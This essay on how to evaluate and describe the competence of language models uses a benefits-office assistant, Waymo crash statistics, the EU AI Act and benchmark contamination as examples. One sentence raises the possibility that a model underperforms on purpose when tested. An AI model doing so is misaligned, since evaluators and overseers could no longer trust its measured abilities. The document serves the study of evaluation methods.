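Developers often train models on people's preferences between pairs of answers, which makes the models refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin think this usually makes attempts rarer but leaves the ability to produce harmful answers in place, since unusual prompts or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. But suppose that after training, no prompt could ever get the model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say the model had lost the ability, but on the conditional analysis it may still have it, because it might be true that the model would succeed if it tried. An evaluator couldn't measure this, since the success rate per attempt is undefined when there are no attempts.

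Philosophers have raised the same problem about people. Someone might dance well if she tried, yet be unable to try because the thought of dancing makes her freeze. Harding and Sharadin reply that they could adopt an existing fix, which requires that the agent have a practically available action that would lead to success if she tried it. For a language model, they measure how available an action is by the probability of the outputs that would count as doing it. This gives the intuitive result for the perfectly trained model. However, sampling software can give almost every string of tokens a tiny probability, so someone still has to decide how improbable an action must be to count as unavailable.

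Other abilities can't be told apart by any behaviour. On some philosophical views, understanding a sentence and being sensitive only to which words occur together might produce identical outputs in every circumstance. Harding and Sharadin concede that their test can't help here and that researchers may have to look inside the model. Even an accurate internal map doesn't guarantee success, though. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a traveller who reads a good map with the compass reversed will get lost as reliably as another traveller with the same map arrives. If two abilities never differ in behaviour, the benefits office has no practical reason to care which one its assistant has.

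Evaluators who may choose any prompt could choose one that contains the full correct reply, which would make almost any model look competent at benefit rules. The conditional analysis excludes this case, because copying explains the output better than applying the rules does. But there is no sharp line between a hint and an answer. The office's product is supposed to work by quoting the relevant regulation in the prompt, but a test of whether the model knows the regulations unaided would have to forbid this.

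Finally, an evaluator who throws out every non-attempt may have little evidence left. Suppose the assistant passes 90 of 100 difficult letters to a clerk and answers the other ten correctly. Its success rate per attempt is 100 percent, but a system that is right only 75 percent of the time would also get all ten right about 6 percent of the time. The ten letters may also have been the easiest. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of cases, and elsewhere they recommend reporting how often it makes an attempt. The attempt rate should be reported alongside the success rate, not treated as a measure of failure, because the office may want the assistant to pass difficult letters to a clerk.

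### Some prompt, or the prompts people use

Even after these repairs, the analysis requires only that *some* conditions produce reliable success. That is a reasonable standard for a claim about a set of weights, but it is too generous for a claim about a product if no user will ever type the prompt that works. Harding and Sharadin's deployment-specific abilities are better suited to claims about products. For a chat website, the evaluator would hold fixed everything the developer controls and vary only what users can vary. In a customer-service product that offers a fixed menu of questions, even the prompt hardly varies. The evaluator should also test only input changes that could occur in use.

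The difference shows up in the arithmetic. Let r(B) be the success rate under conditions B, and let w(B) be the share of actual use that takes place under them. The generic claim concerns the largest r(B). The claim about the deployed product concerns the average

R = Σ w(B) · r(B).

Suppose the assistant gets 97 percent of letters right when clerks use the vendor's request template and 80 percent when they write requests in their own words. The vendor can truthfully say that the assistant succeeds 97 percent of the time under some conditions. If one clerk in five uses the template and all clerks handle similar letters, about 83 percent of the office's letters will be right (0.2 × 97 + 0.8 × 80). The office could raise that figure without changing the model by building the template into the product, so that clerks normally use it.

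Deployment can also make a claim of competence easier to satisfy. Kevin might work for an auctioneer who shows him only vases he has seen before. Harding and Sharadin say that he has the ability to detect forgeries in that job, although he lacks it in general. Similarly, an office that received only letters with known answers could reasonably buy an assistant that only looked up those answers.

### How high the rate must be

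Nothing in the conditional analysis fixes the rate r. For a helpful task, a rough threshold follows from what success and failure are worth. If a correct draft saves an amount b and a wrong one costs an amount c, using the drafts pays off on average when r · b is greater than (1 − r) · c, which means

r > c / (b + c).

Ruth's threshold of 9 in 10, for drafts that a clerk checks, makes sense if a wrong draft does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. Samir's threshold of 99 in 100, for replies sent without review, implies that an error does 99 times as much harm as a correct reply does good. That is plausible if the error makes a family miss an appeal deadline. A model can meet an average threshold and still make errors that no benefit would justify, so the office might set a separate limit for those.

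Harmful tasks call for a much lower threshold, because an attacker can discard the failures and keep the success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95 percent chance in 300. A safety team should therefore ask how many attempts an attacker could make and whether the attacker could recognise a success. For the same reason, a low success rate can be good enough for a helpful task if the outputs are easy to check. A programmer with reliable automatic tests can run a model twenty times and keep the one program that passes, but the benefits office has no such test for letters.

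### Failures that have other causes

Evaluators of language models are usually quick to doubt that a success shows competence, but Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that evaluators are too slow to doubt that a failure shows a lack of it. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, without mentioning knowledge. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows that this capacity is missing.

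Sometimes a test also requires an irrelevant skill. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf describe, tested whether models track English grammar. In one version, they asked the model which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". In the other, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. Models often did better on the second version. Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill, which many fluent human speakers also lack.

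A similar problem affected a comparison between language models and people. Researchers had found that people were better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been given.

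Too little computation can also be an obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf report that models often get problems wrong when they must answer at once but solve them after writing out intermediate steps. Huginn, an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it produces a word, showed the same effect without any written steps. In one item, someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars needs larger jars, and the model had to fill in what was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. A third kind of obstacle is interference inside the network, where one process disrupts another that would have found the answer.

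A model may also underperform when evaluators test it, which is one more reason not to equate its score with its limit.

Evaluators could use these excuses to defend any claim of competence against any evidence, so the excuses need testing too. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, compare a model to a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor should doubt that the student understands arithmetic, unless another explanation of the failures is at least as good. They think such an explanation exists when language models miscount the letter r in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to its letters. An evaluator can test this kind of explanation by removing the suspected obstacle, for example by putting spaces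 between the letters. If the model still fails, the excuse is much less plausible.

Researchers don't always agree about what is auxiliary. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average human performance at completing letter patterns. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models' performance fell. They took this as evidence against a general competence for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. The drop in scores fits both explanations. Whether counting is part of the competence depends on how one describes the task. A user who needs analogies in unfamiliar alphabets also needs the counting.

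For the same reason, a failure that doesn't count against the competence of the weights may still count against that of the product. If the benefits assistant misreads case numbers because of its tokenizer, the model inside may be fully able to apply the rules, but the tenant still gets the answer to someone else's case.

Millière and Rathkopf criticise a second bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", which is dismissing a machine's success because the machine didn't achieve it in a human way. They argue that a network with a general method for addition is competent at addition, even if no person adds that way. A giant table of memorised sums would not be competent, because it couldn't handle sums it doesn't contain.

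How evaluators treat human errors can also distort the comparison. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. Evaluators do this if they require near-perfect accuracy from a model but dismiss a person's mistakes as slips. To be consistent, they can either make allowances for both or count the errors of both under matched conditions.

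### Whether the distinction fits language models

Not everyone accepts that language models have a competence that their performance can hide, as people do. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, start from sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". People struggle with this sentence even though it is grammatical, whereas "John ate apple the" is ungrammatical. The difficulty of the first kind of sentence grows with each level of nesting and eases if a pronoun replaces the innermost noun. Linguists explain the contrast by saying that people know the grammar of the nested sentence but run short of working memory while applying it.

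Ziv and colleagues see nothing in the design or behaviour of current language models to support the same explanation, and no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how the models handle nested clauses. They also object that a model's scores measure how likely a sentence is, whereas people can recognise a sentence as correct but unlikely, or as likely but incorrect. So a model that assigns "every child has studied" a higher probability under Hu and Frank's method may have learned a rule of grammar, or only which words tend to follow which. Ziv and colleagues don't think that asking the model gives better access to a notion of correctness either.

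The evidence in Millière and Rathkopf partly answers this. Extra computation turns failures into successes for some models, but the clearest cases involve mathematics, science and common sense, not nested clauses. Lampinen's experiment used nested clauses, but it changed the examples in the prompt, not the time or memory available. So these results don't refute the specific claim about grammar. That claim is also narrower than it first appears, because Ziv and colleagues are asking whether language models are good theories of the human mind. A claim that an assistant can answer letters needs only a weaker distinction, between what the system did in one test and what it would do under other stated conditions. This distinction applies to any machine whose results depend on how people use it.

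### Comparing models fairly

Harding and Sharadin argue that comparing two models' scores on the same prompt can be unfair, because the prompt may suit one model and hinder the other. To compare competences, they would find the conditions in which each model does best, excluding prompts on which it isn't attempting the task. They contrast this with HELM, a large evaluation project that deliberately used the same prompts for every model. HELM's developers regarded prompts as part of users' behaviour. Harding and Sharadin reply with their distinction between a model's abilities and its users' abilities.

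Their proposal creates a practical risk, since a developer can spend weeks finding prompts for its own model and only an afternoon on a rival's. Spending equal effort on each model would help. Evaluators should also choose the prompt on one set of items and report the score on another, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. If ten prompts all have a true success rate of 80 percent and an evaluator tries each on a different set of 100 items, the highest of the ten scores will average about 86 percent.

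The benefits office might then face a choice like this one, with invented figures from fresh letters.

| | Clerks' own requests | Best prompt found with equal effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90% correct | 91% correct |
| Model B | 84% correct | 96% correct |

Model B has the greater competence by Harding and Sharadin's standard, and the office should choose it if the vendor will build the better prompt into the product. But if clerks keep writing their own requests, the office will get more correct letters from Model A.

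## How broadly to describe the task and its conditions

Suppose the vendor updates the benefits assistant and the office tests the new version on 1,000 letters. The assistant answers 98 percent of the 900 routine letters correctly but only 40 percent of the 100 unusual ones, which makes 92.2 percent overall (0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 40). An office in a harbour town then buys the same product. Many people there are self-employed or do seasonal work, and half of the letters are unusual. If the assistant is as accurate on each kind of letter as before, it will answer 69 percent of the harbour town's letters correctly (0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 40).

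| Letters that count as cases of the task | Correct replies |
| --- | --- |
| Routine letters | 98% |
| Unusual letters | 40% |
| All letters, in the mix the benefits office receives | 92.2% |
| All letters, in the mix the harbour town receives | 69% |

Every row uses the same system, prompts and settings. We have to decide which letters count, and in what proportions, before we can say which figure is the assistant's competence at answering letters. The 92.2 percent has no special standing, since it depends on one town's mix of letters. The separate rates for routine and unusual letters are more useful to a new buyer, who can combine them with its own mix, but only if "unusual" means much the same thing in both towns.

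The 40 percent rate for unusual letters may not hold in the harbour town. The 100 unusual letters could consist of 40 from self-employed people, of which the model answered 70 percent correctly, and 60 from people who moved house during a claim, of which it answered 20 percent correctly. The harbour town's unusual letters come mostly from the self-employed, so 40 percent would then be too pessimistic there. The office could keep dividing the letters into narrower groups, but the groups would eventually have too few letters to give a precise rate. A rate of 40 percent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points when measured on 100 letters, and about 30 when measured on ten.

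### The generality problem

Philosophers met this difficulty in the theory of knowledge. According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998) argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that this theory has no definite content until its defenders explain which process they mean.

In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. A particular chain of events in her eyes and brain caused her belief. That chain happened only once, so it has no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process has one, and the chain belongs to endlessly many types. One type is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. Another is judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, which may be more reliable still.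 A third is identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people generally do badly because most solid obstructions, unlike Smith's window, are opaque.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. First, the rule for choosing the type must be general, rather than letting people pick types case by case to get the verdict they want. They compare such picking to claiming that the "suitable" type of horse wins races, but calling a horse suitable only after it has won. Second, the rule must give plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified. Third, it must not rely implicitly on the notion of justification, as it would with a type like "belief based on adequate evidence".

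They find that familiar categories are too broad. A quick glance is enough to justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. They also find that scientific categories are too numerous. When a pot of water boils at sea level, the event counts as water boiling at that pressure, as water boiling, and as a liquid boiling, and physicists use all three categories.

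Describing the process as narrowly as possible also fails. Suppose Jones identifies a tree as an elm because he counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six and gets nine, which he believes is the magic number for elms. If only elms have that number of notches, a process exactly like his will always lead to the truth, so his superstition will count as perfectly reliable. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for solving this problem "worse than bleak".

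The same argument applies to a language model. Suppose the assistant correctly tells a tenant called Dana that she will keep her housing support when she takes a second job. That reply is a single event, so it is right or wrong but has no success rate. To estimate how often the assistant would get such questions right, an evaluator has to group Dana's letter with others. The group could be letters about benefits, letters about housing support, letters about a change of income, letters of under 200 words or letters that arrived on a Tuesday, and the assistant may have a different success rate on each. The evaluator can also describe the conditions narrowly, as the exact words of the clerk's request, or broadly, as "a request with the tenant's income attached".

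Reliabilists need a single type to settle whether a belief is justified, but evaluators can name the type in the competence claim itself, as Ruth and Samir did. The problem of choosing a type remains when the claim leaves it unstated, and when someone has to decide whether to trust one reply. Dana needs to know how far to trust the assistant on one particular letter. If second jobs are among the things that make a letter unusual, the 92.2 percent figure for letters in general would make her far too confident.

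### Ordinary descriptions and algorithms

The philosophers Erik Olsson and Martin Jönsson argue that the relevant type is the one people naturally have in mind. They reason that people largely agree when they describe how someone came to a belief, using words such as "seeing", "hearing" or "speculating". Jönsson has tested this by experiment.

For the assistant, that type would be something like "answering letters about benefits". This describes well what a buyer will take an advertisement to mean, and a vendor who means something narrower ought to say so. But it is a weak guide to whether to trust a reply, because the natural description is broad and covers letters with very different success rates. People may also describe the process wrongly. Conee and Feldman imagine an observer who thinks that Smith identified a bird from a brief glimpse in bad light, when she recognised its song. Observers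 of a language model make the same mistake if they say it is reasoning about two sentences when it is only matching words, as BERT often did.

Another philosopher, Jack Lyons, classifies events by the procedure they follow, regardless of what observers think. On his account, two events belong to the same type if and only if they follow the same complete algorithm with the same parameter values. He was writing about the algorithms of human thought, and by a parameter he means a factor that systematically changes the processing, not one that affects only whether the result is true.

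Lyons's rule gives a very broad type for a neural network. Every letter passes through the same layers and the same weights, so routine and unusual letters fall under one type, and its rate is still 92.2 percent in one town and 69 percent in the other. The rule makes finer distinctions when the scaffold processes some letters differently. If the scaffold sends every letter that mentions two benefits through an extra checking step, those letters follow a different algorithm and should have their own rate. The network might also contain separate mechanisms for different kinds of letter, but researchers would have to examine the weights to find out.

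### Splitting by statistics

James Beebe's proposal seems closer to what a data analyst would do. He first groups together events in which the same kind of cognitive system solves the same kind of problem by the same procedure. He then divides the group by any factor that makes a difference to success. In symbols, factor F is relevant to type T if

P(correct | T and F) ≠ P(correct | T).

The right type for a particular case is the broadest group containing it that no relevant factor can divide further. Unusualness is relevant to the assistant's letters because the success rate drops from 92.2 percent to 40 percent when a letter is unusual. Beebe would therefore separate the unusual letters, then separate the self-employed from the people who moved house, and keep dividing in this way.

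It is hard to know when to stop narrowing the description of a task. In Lyons's example, someone tries to multiply two numbers by adding them. For positive whole numbers, m + n = m × n means that (m − 1)(n − 1) = 1, which is true only when both numbers are 2. Adding therefore gives the right product for 1 of the 100 pairs of numbers up to 10, 1 of the 16 pairs up to 4, and 1 of the 4 pairs up to 2. Because the size of the numbers makes a difference at every step, Beebe's rule leads to the type "multiplying 2 by 2 by adding", which is perfectly reliable but doesn't show that the person can multiply.

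Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that the fault is general. Either Beebe's rule picks out no definite type, or reliability becomes equivalent to truth. The second outcome can be seen in the assistant's results, where some property separates the 922 correct replies from the 78 incorrect ones, even if it is only membership of a list of reference numbers. If the evaluator splits the letters by that property, the success rate is 100 percent in one group and zero in the other, and these rates only repeat the marks. Dutant and Olsson consider several repairs, including a restriction to natural kinds, and find serious problems with all of them.

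An evaluator who searches the results for patterns runs a milder version of the same risk. Suppose the office tests 50 features of its letters at the usual 5 percent significance level, and none of them is related to success. If the features are independent, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will seem to matter (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The office should therefore choose its features before it sees the marks, or confirm any split on new letters. Beebe's test is still useful for checking a type chosen for other reasons. If long routine letters succeed half as often as short ones, "routine letters" is too broad a description to rely on.

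### Counting only similar cases

Another proposal keeps the type broad and restricts the cases over which its reliability is measured. The argument for it starts from the fact that hardly any AI systems are reliable over all possible inputs. In 2019 Alcorn and colleagues tested an image-recognition program on vehicles in unusual positions, and it misclassified 97 percent of the possible poses, in one case labelling an overturned school bus a snowplow. Yet it recognised vehicles in ordinary positions very well, and it would be odd to say that nobody could ever be justified in believing its classifications. If people sometimes can be, the reliability that matters must be reliability over a smaller range of inputs.

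Even if we narrow the range to normal cases, an average over them can mislead. The philosopher Peter Graham suggests measuring a process in the circumstances in which it acquired its function. This works well for a young bird that recognises its parents in the nest, but it is less clear what those circumstances are for an AI system. They might be the ones in the training data, but training data can leave out normal cases. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru found that programs for classifying faces by gender were right about 99 percent of the time for light-skinned men and, in the worst case, 65 percent of the time for dark-skinned women. Both groups have normal faces, so an average over normal faces would hide this difference.

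The proposal therefore starts from the actual case and limits the range to inputs that are close to the actual input and for which the system gave, or should have given, a similar answer. The system's success over this range must also not be accidental.

Restricting the range by answer makes a difference even when the overall rate is high. Suppose the assistant tells 50 tenants that they have missed the deadline for an appeal, and 35 of them really have. It also overlooks a missed deadline in 15 other letters. The range for judging what it says about missed deadlines then contains these 65 letters, and the assistant was right about 35 of them, or 54 percent. A tenant who reads that the deadline has passed should give this figure more weight than the overall rate of 92.2 percent.

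The restriction by input needs a measure of distance. One candidate, which Wachter and colleagues used in 2017 in work on explaining automated decisions, is

distance(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where xₖ and x′ₖ are the values of feature k in the two cases, and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature typically varies. Dividing by it stops features with large numbers, such as income, from swamping the rest. If one tenant has a monthly income of 1,400 and two children, another has 1,600 and three, and the typical variations are 400 and 1, the distance between them is 200/400 + 1/1 = 1.5. The office could then find the assistant's success rate on all letters within, say, a distance of 2 from Dana's.

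This is the best proposal so far for someone deciding whether to believe a particular reply, and it avoids the worst problems with Beebe's. The evaluator doesn't choose the range by looking at the marks, and a range of reasonable size around 2 × 2 would include 2 × 3 and 3 × 3, where adding gives the wrong answer. But it doesn't solve the generality problem, because someone still has to choose the features, their weights and the size of the range. Two tenants aged 64 and 65 are very close by this measure, yet if a different benefit begins at 65, their letters call for different rules. A good measure of distance for benefits letters would have to reflect the regulations, and whoever designed it would be deciding which letters are cases of the same task.

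### Letting the decision choose the type

That leaves the view that the evaluator's purpose fixes the type. Mark Heller makes a related claim in the philosophical debate, that context settles what people mean by "reliable". Conee and Feldman agree that it sometimes does. In their example, a man lists three ways to start his old car: rolling it downhill, jump-starting it, and praying before he turns the key. If he jump-starts the car and says that the process he just used is reliable, everyone knows which type he means. But people who say that Smith knows there is a maple outside have given no such list, and may not be thinking about types of process.

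The objection has less force against evaluators, because they can write the list down. The decision at hand usually suggests what to include. If the benefits office must either post every reply unread or have clerks check every reply, it needs the success rate across all its letters, in the proportions it receives them. If clerks can set aside the unusual letters first, it needs separate rates for the usual and unusual ones. A workable rule is to group letters that the office will treat alike, and to separate them when a difference in success would lead the office to treat them differently. The description can leave out the day a letter arrives, because the office won't change its procedure by day.

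The decision also shows how much a change in the mix matters. If u is the share of unusual letters, the overall rate in percent is

R = 98(1 − u) + 40u = 98 − 58u.

An office that needs at least 90 percent can therefore tolerate a share of unusual cases of up to 8/58, or about 14 percent. The benefits office, at 10 percent, is below that limit, and the harbour town is far above it. Both offices can decide without settling what the assistant's competence "really" is.

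Competence is still not a matter of opinion, because the purpose determines only what is tested, and the result depends on the marks. A more serious worry is that an interested party may choose the purpose after seeing the results. A vendor could define routine letters as the ones the assistant tends to answer correctly, which would make the 98 percent as uninformative as the victories of the suitable horse. The description therefore has to be written down before the test, using features that a clerk can recognise without seeing the assistant's reply.

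Conee and Feldman would be right that none of this rescues reliabilism, since whether a tenant's belief is justified doesn't depend on what the office is planning, but the office wasn't asking for a theory of justification.

### Operational design domains and the Waymo case

Makers of automated vehicles specify in advance the conditions in which they designed the driving system to work, such as certain areas, kinds of road, weather and times of day. These conditions are called the vehicle's operational design domain. The engineering body SAE International builds this idea into its scale of automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, explains in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that a Level 4 vehicle can do all the driving without human supervision under certain conditions, and a Level 5 vehicle could do so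 under all conditions. No Level 5 vehicle exists yet. The two levels may involve equal skill on a given stretch of road, since they differ in the range of conditions they cover.

The driverless taxi company Waymo operates at Level 4, and in California it needs a regulator's approval to widen its domain. On 21 November 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an expansion into more of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*.

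Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and were in 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same cities. That comparison depends heavily on how the miles were divided among cities, because human crash rates differ widely between them. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

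| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |

The human figure in the last row is an average of the city figures weighted by Waymo's miles, so it estimates how often people would crash if they drove where Waymo does. If Waymo had split its miles evenly between Phoenix and Los Angeles, the same city rates would have produced a reduction of 68 percent. Waymo also weights the human rates within each city towards the districts where its cars drive most. It can't yet adjust for time of day, which also affects crash rates, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

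The measured crash rate also depends on what counts as a failure. IIHS researchers studied driverless trips from 2021 to 2024 and counted crashes that a person would typically report to the police, with or without injuries. They found a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers overall, 76 percent below in Phoenix, 71 percent below in Los Angeles and only 35 percent below in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 percent higher, on a small sample. San Francisco has the largest reduction of any city in Waymo's figures for injury crashes but a fairly small one in the IIHS figures. The analyses also differ in years and methods, so the definition of a crash probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Both support the claim that Waymo's cars crash less often than people in these cities taken together, but they give much less support to any single percentage as a measure of how well the cars drive.

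Despite both figures, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 six days earlier. Another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but continued its service on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week.

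The ban and the 82 percent figure are compatible. Waymo's human benchmark covers surface streets and excludes freeways. The company also says that the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so a count of crashes would not have included them on any kind of road. "Waymo's cars drive more safely than people" sounds like a claim about driving in general, but the evidence for it covers only some outcomes, on surface streets.

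The DMV had to choose how broadly to describe the failure. The incidents involved closures and police operations. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that a federal recall filing in June had already described more than a dozen cases of Waymo's cars entering closed freeway work zones. A ban on driving through freeway work zones would have matched those failures more closely, but it would have been hard to make effective because a car can't avoid a closure it doesn't recognise. The freeway-wide ban was easier to apply, since anyone can tell whether a car is on a freeway, but it also stopped trips on open freeways that the cars might have handled well. According to Potter, the DMV will want proof that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction.

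The benefits office faces the same choice if it wants to use the assistant only for routine letters. Suppose its sorting step catches 80 of the 100 unusual letters and also sets aside 45 routine ones by mistake. The assistant then receives 855 routine letters and 20 unusual ones. If those 20 are no harder than the other unusual letters, it will answer 96.7 percent of the letters it receives correctly. It would reach 98 percent only if the sorting were perfect. If the assistant does its own sorting, the letters it misreads may be the same ones it fails to set aside.

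### Intended purpose and general-purpose models in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also relies on a description written in advance. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider therefore specifies both the task type and the conditions. Its wording can have legal effects, because the Act lists as high-risk systems intended for public authorities to use in evaluating people's eligibility for essential benefits. A tool offered for deciding benefit claims can therefore be classed as high-risk when a tool offered for drafting letters is not, even if both contain the same model.

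A designer's intention would be an unreliable measure of competence, because designers may achieve less or more than they intended. The developers of GPT-3, an early large language model, were probably surprised by how many language tasks it could do, and it would be strange to deny it those abilities because nobody had planned them. Intended purpose is more useful for assigning responsibility, because providers can use it to decide which conditions to test, and buyers can use it to see which uses the provider stands behind. The Act also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, so providers can't avoid responsibility for every other use by leaving it out of the manual. Such misuse might include a clerk pasting in a kind of letter that the vendor never mentioned.

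This approach doesn't work for a model that its developer sells for no particular purpose. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model must, among other things, be capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Whether a model meets this condition depends on how one counts tasks. Answering letters about housing support and answering letters about child allowances could be one task or two, so a model that does both could look narrow or broad. The definition also sets no success rate for performing a task "competently".

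In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose, as a rough indication, if developers used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training computation is much easier to measure than a range of tasks, but it measures what went into the model, not what the model can do. The Commission therefore allows exceptions. A model above the threshold that can only transcribe speech does not count, because its range of tasks is too narrow. Someone still has to judge whether a model's range is too narrow.

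## What the training data shows about a success

The text a model was trained on matters more for interpreting a correct answer than the amount of computation used in training, which is what the European Commission's threshold counts. Suppose one of the 500 multiple-choice questions on the vendor's benchmark describes a tenant who received a decision dated 3 March and appealed on 9 April. Appeals are due within 30 days, so hers was a week late, and the assistant picks that answer from four options. This is some evidence that the model can apply the deadline rule if the question was new to it, but hardly any if the question and its answer were in the training data.

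The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(correct | the model can apply the rule) / P(correct | it cannot).

On a new question, a model that can apply the rule might be right 95 percent of the time and one that has to guess 25 percent, so a correct answer is 3.8 times as likely from the first model. If both have memorised the answer, they might be right 99 and 97 percent of the time. The ratio is then only about 1.02, so a correct answer is almost no evidence that a model can apply the rule.

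### Four ways to have learned the answer

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It covers the first two rows of this table.

| What the training data contained | What the correct answer supports |
| --- | --- |
| The question itself, with its answer | The model can reproduce this answer |
| A near copy, with another tenant's name and different wording | It can recognise this problem when the wording changes |
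| Thousands of four-option questions about other rules | It is practised at this kind of test, which may account for part of its score |
| Many varied problems about deadlines in contracts, courts and libraries | It can probably work out deadlines it hasn't met before |

One model's training data can contain all four. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as reproducing or retrieving an earlier string of text almost exactly. This typically works only if the wording changes very little. The paper also warns against treating every correct recall as memorisation. A clerk who knows that the limit is 30 days also recalls it.

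Memorising a test does not show that a model lacks the competence. *Memory Dial* (2026) trained models with an adjustable pressure to memorise. Across 30 pairings of model and benchmark, increasing the pressure raised accuracy on items the models had seen, while accuracy on unseen items stayed flat. The inflated scores were weak evidence of the models' ability on new items, but that ability was no worse than before.

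### Searching the training text

The most direct check is to look for the test items in the training text. Developers usually search for shared strings of characters or words, which finds exact copies and misses reworded ones. To find the reworded ones, a researcher can turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists u and v is

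similarity(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for benchmark items in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They embedded about 260 gigabytes of text: all the data from the later stages of training and a 1 percent sample of the rest. For two programming benchmarks, they then had a language model judge which of the closest matches set the same problem. They found near copies of every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76 percent of the items in CodeForces, which is harder. One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training text contained a differently written function that does the same thing. This exercise is so common that almost any training data that teaches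 programming would include it.

Developers' string filters would have caught few of these. The best one removed 6.5 percent of the confirmed near copies of CodeForces items. Some exact copies also got through. One of Olmo 3's training sets contained at least 49.5 percent of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed this.

Near copies can also raise scores on items that have no copy. Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 training examples with near copies of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. After training, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the *other* half of MuSR than the same models trained on clean data. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent late in training. The researchers call such gains shallow when they don't extend to related benchmarks.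 Their evidence that the MuSR gains don't extend is weaker, because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the benchmark they compared with MuSR. In a separate experiment, near copies of MBPP items raised Olmo 3's score on a related programming benchmark from 55.3 to 67.0 percent.

### When the training data is secret

Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so they look for traces of it in a model's behaviour. One method, dataset inference, compares the suspect benchmark with a similar set of items that the model can't have seen. The auditor measures how well the model predicts the text of each set and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. Another method places one benchmark item before another in the prompt. The first item usually helps the model predict the second if the benchmark is unfamiliar, but helps less or even makes the prediction worse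 if the model was trained on that benchmark.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, checked three such methods, mostly on models whose training data is known. Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. Dataset inference wrongly indicated that all three sizes of OLMo 2 had trained on parts of two benchmarks, probably because the sets it compared differed in style or difficulty. The method that adds examples gave similar scores to the parts of a benchmark that a model had trained on and the parts it hadn't. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data remain the most reliable basis for claiming that a benchmark is clean. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that small changes in wording can also alter such verdicts.

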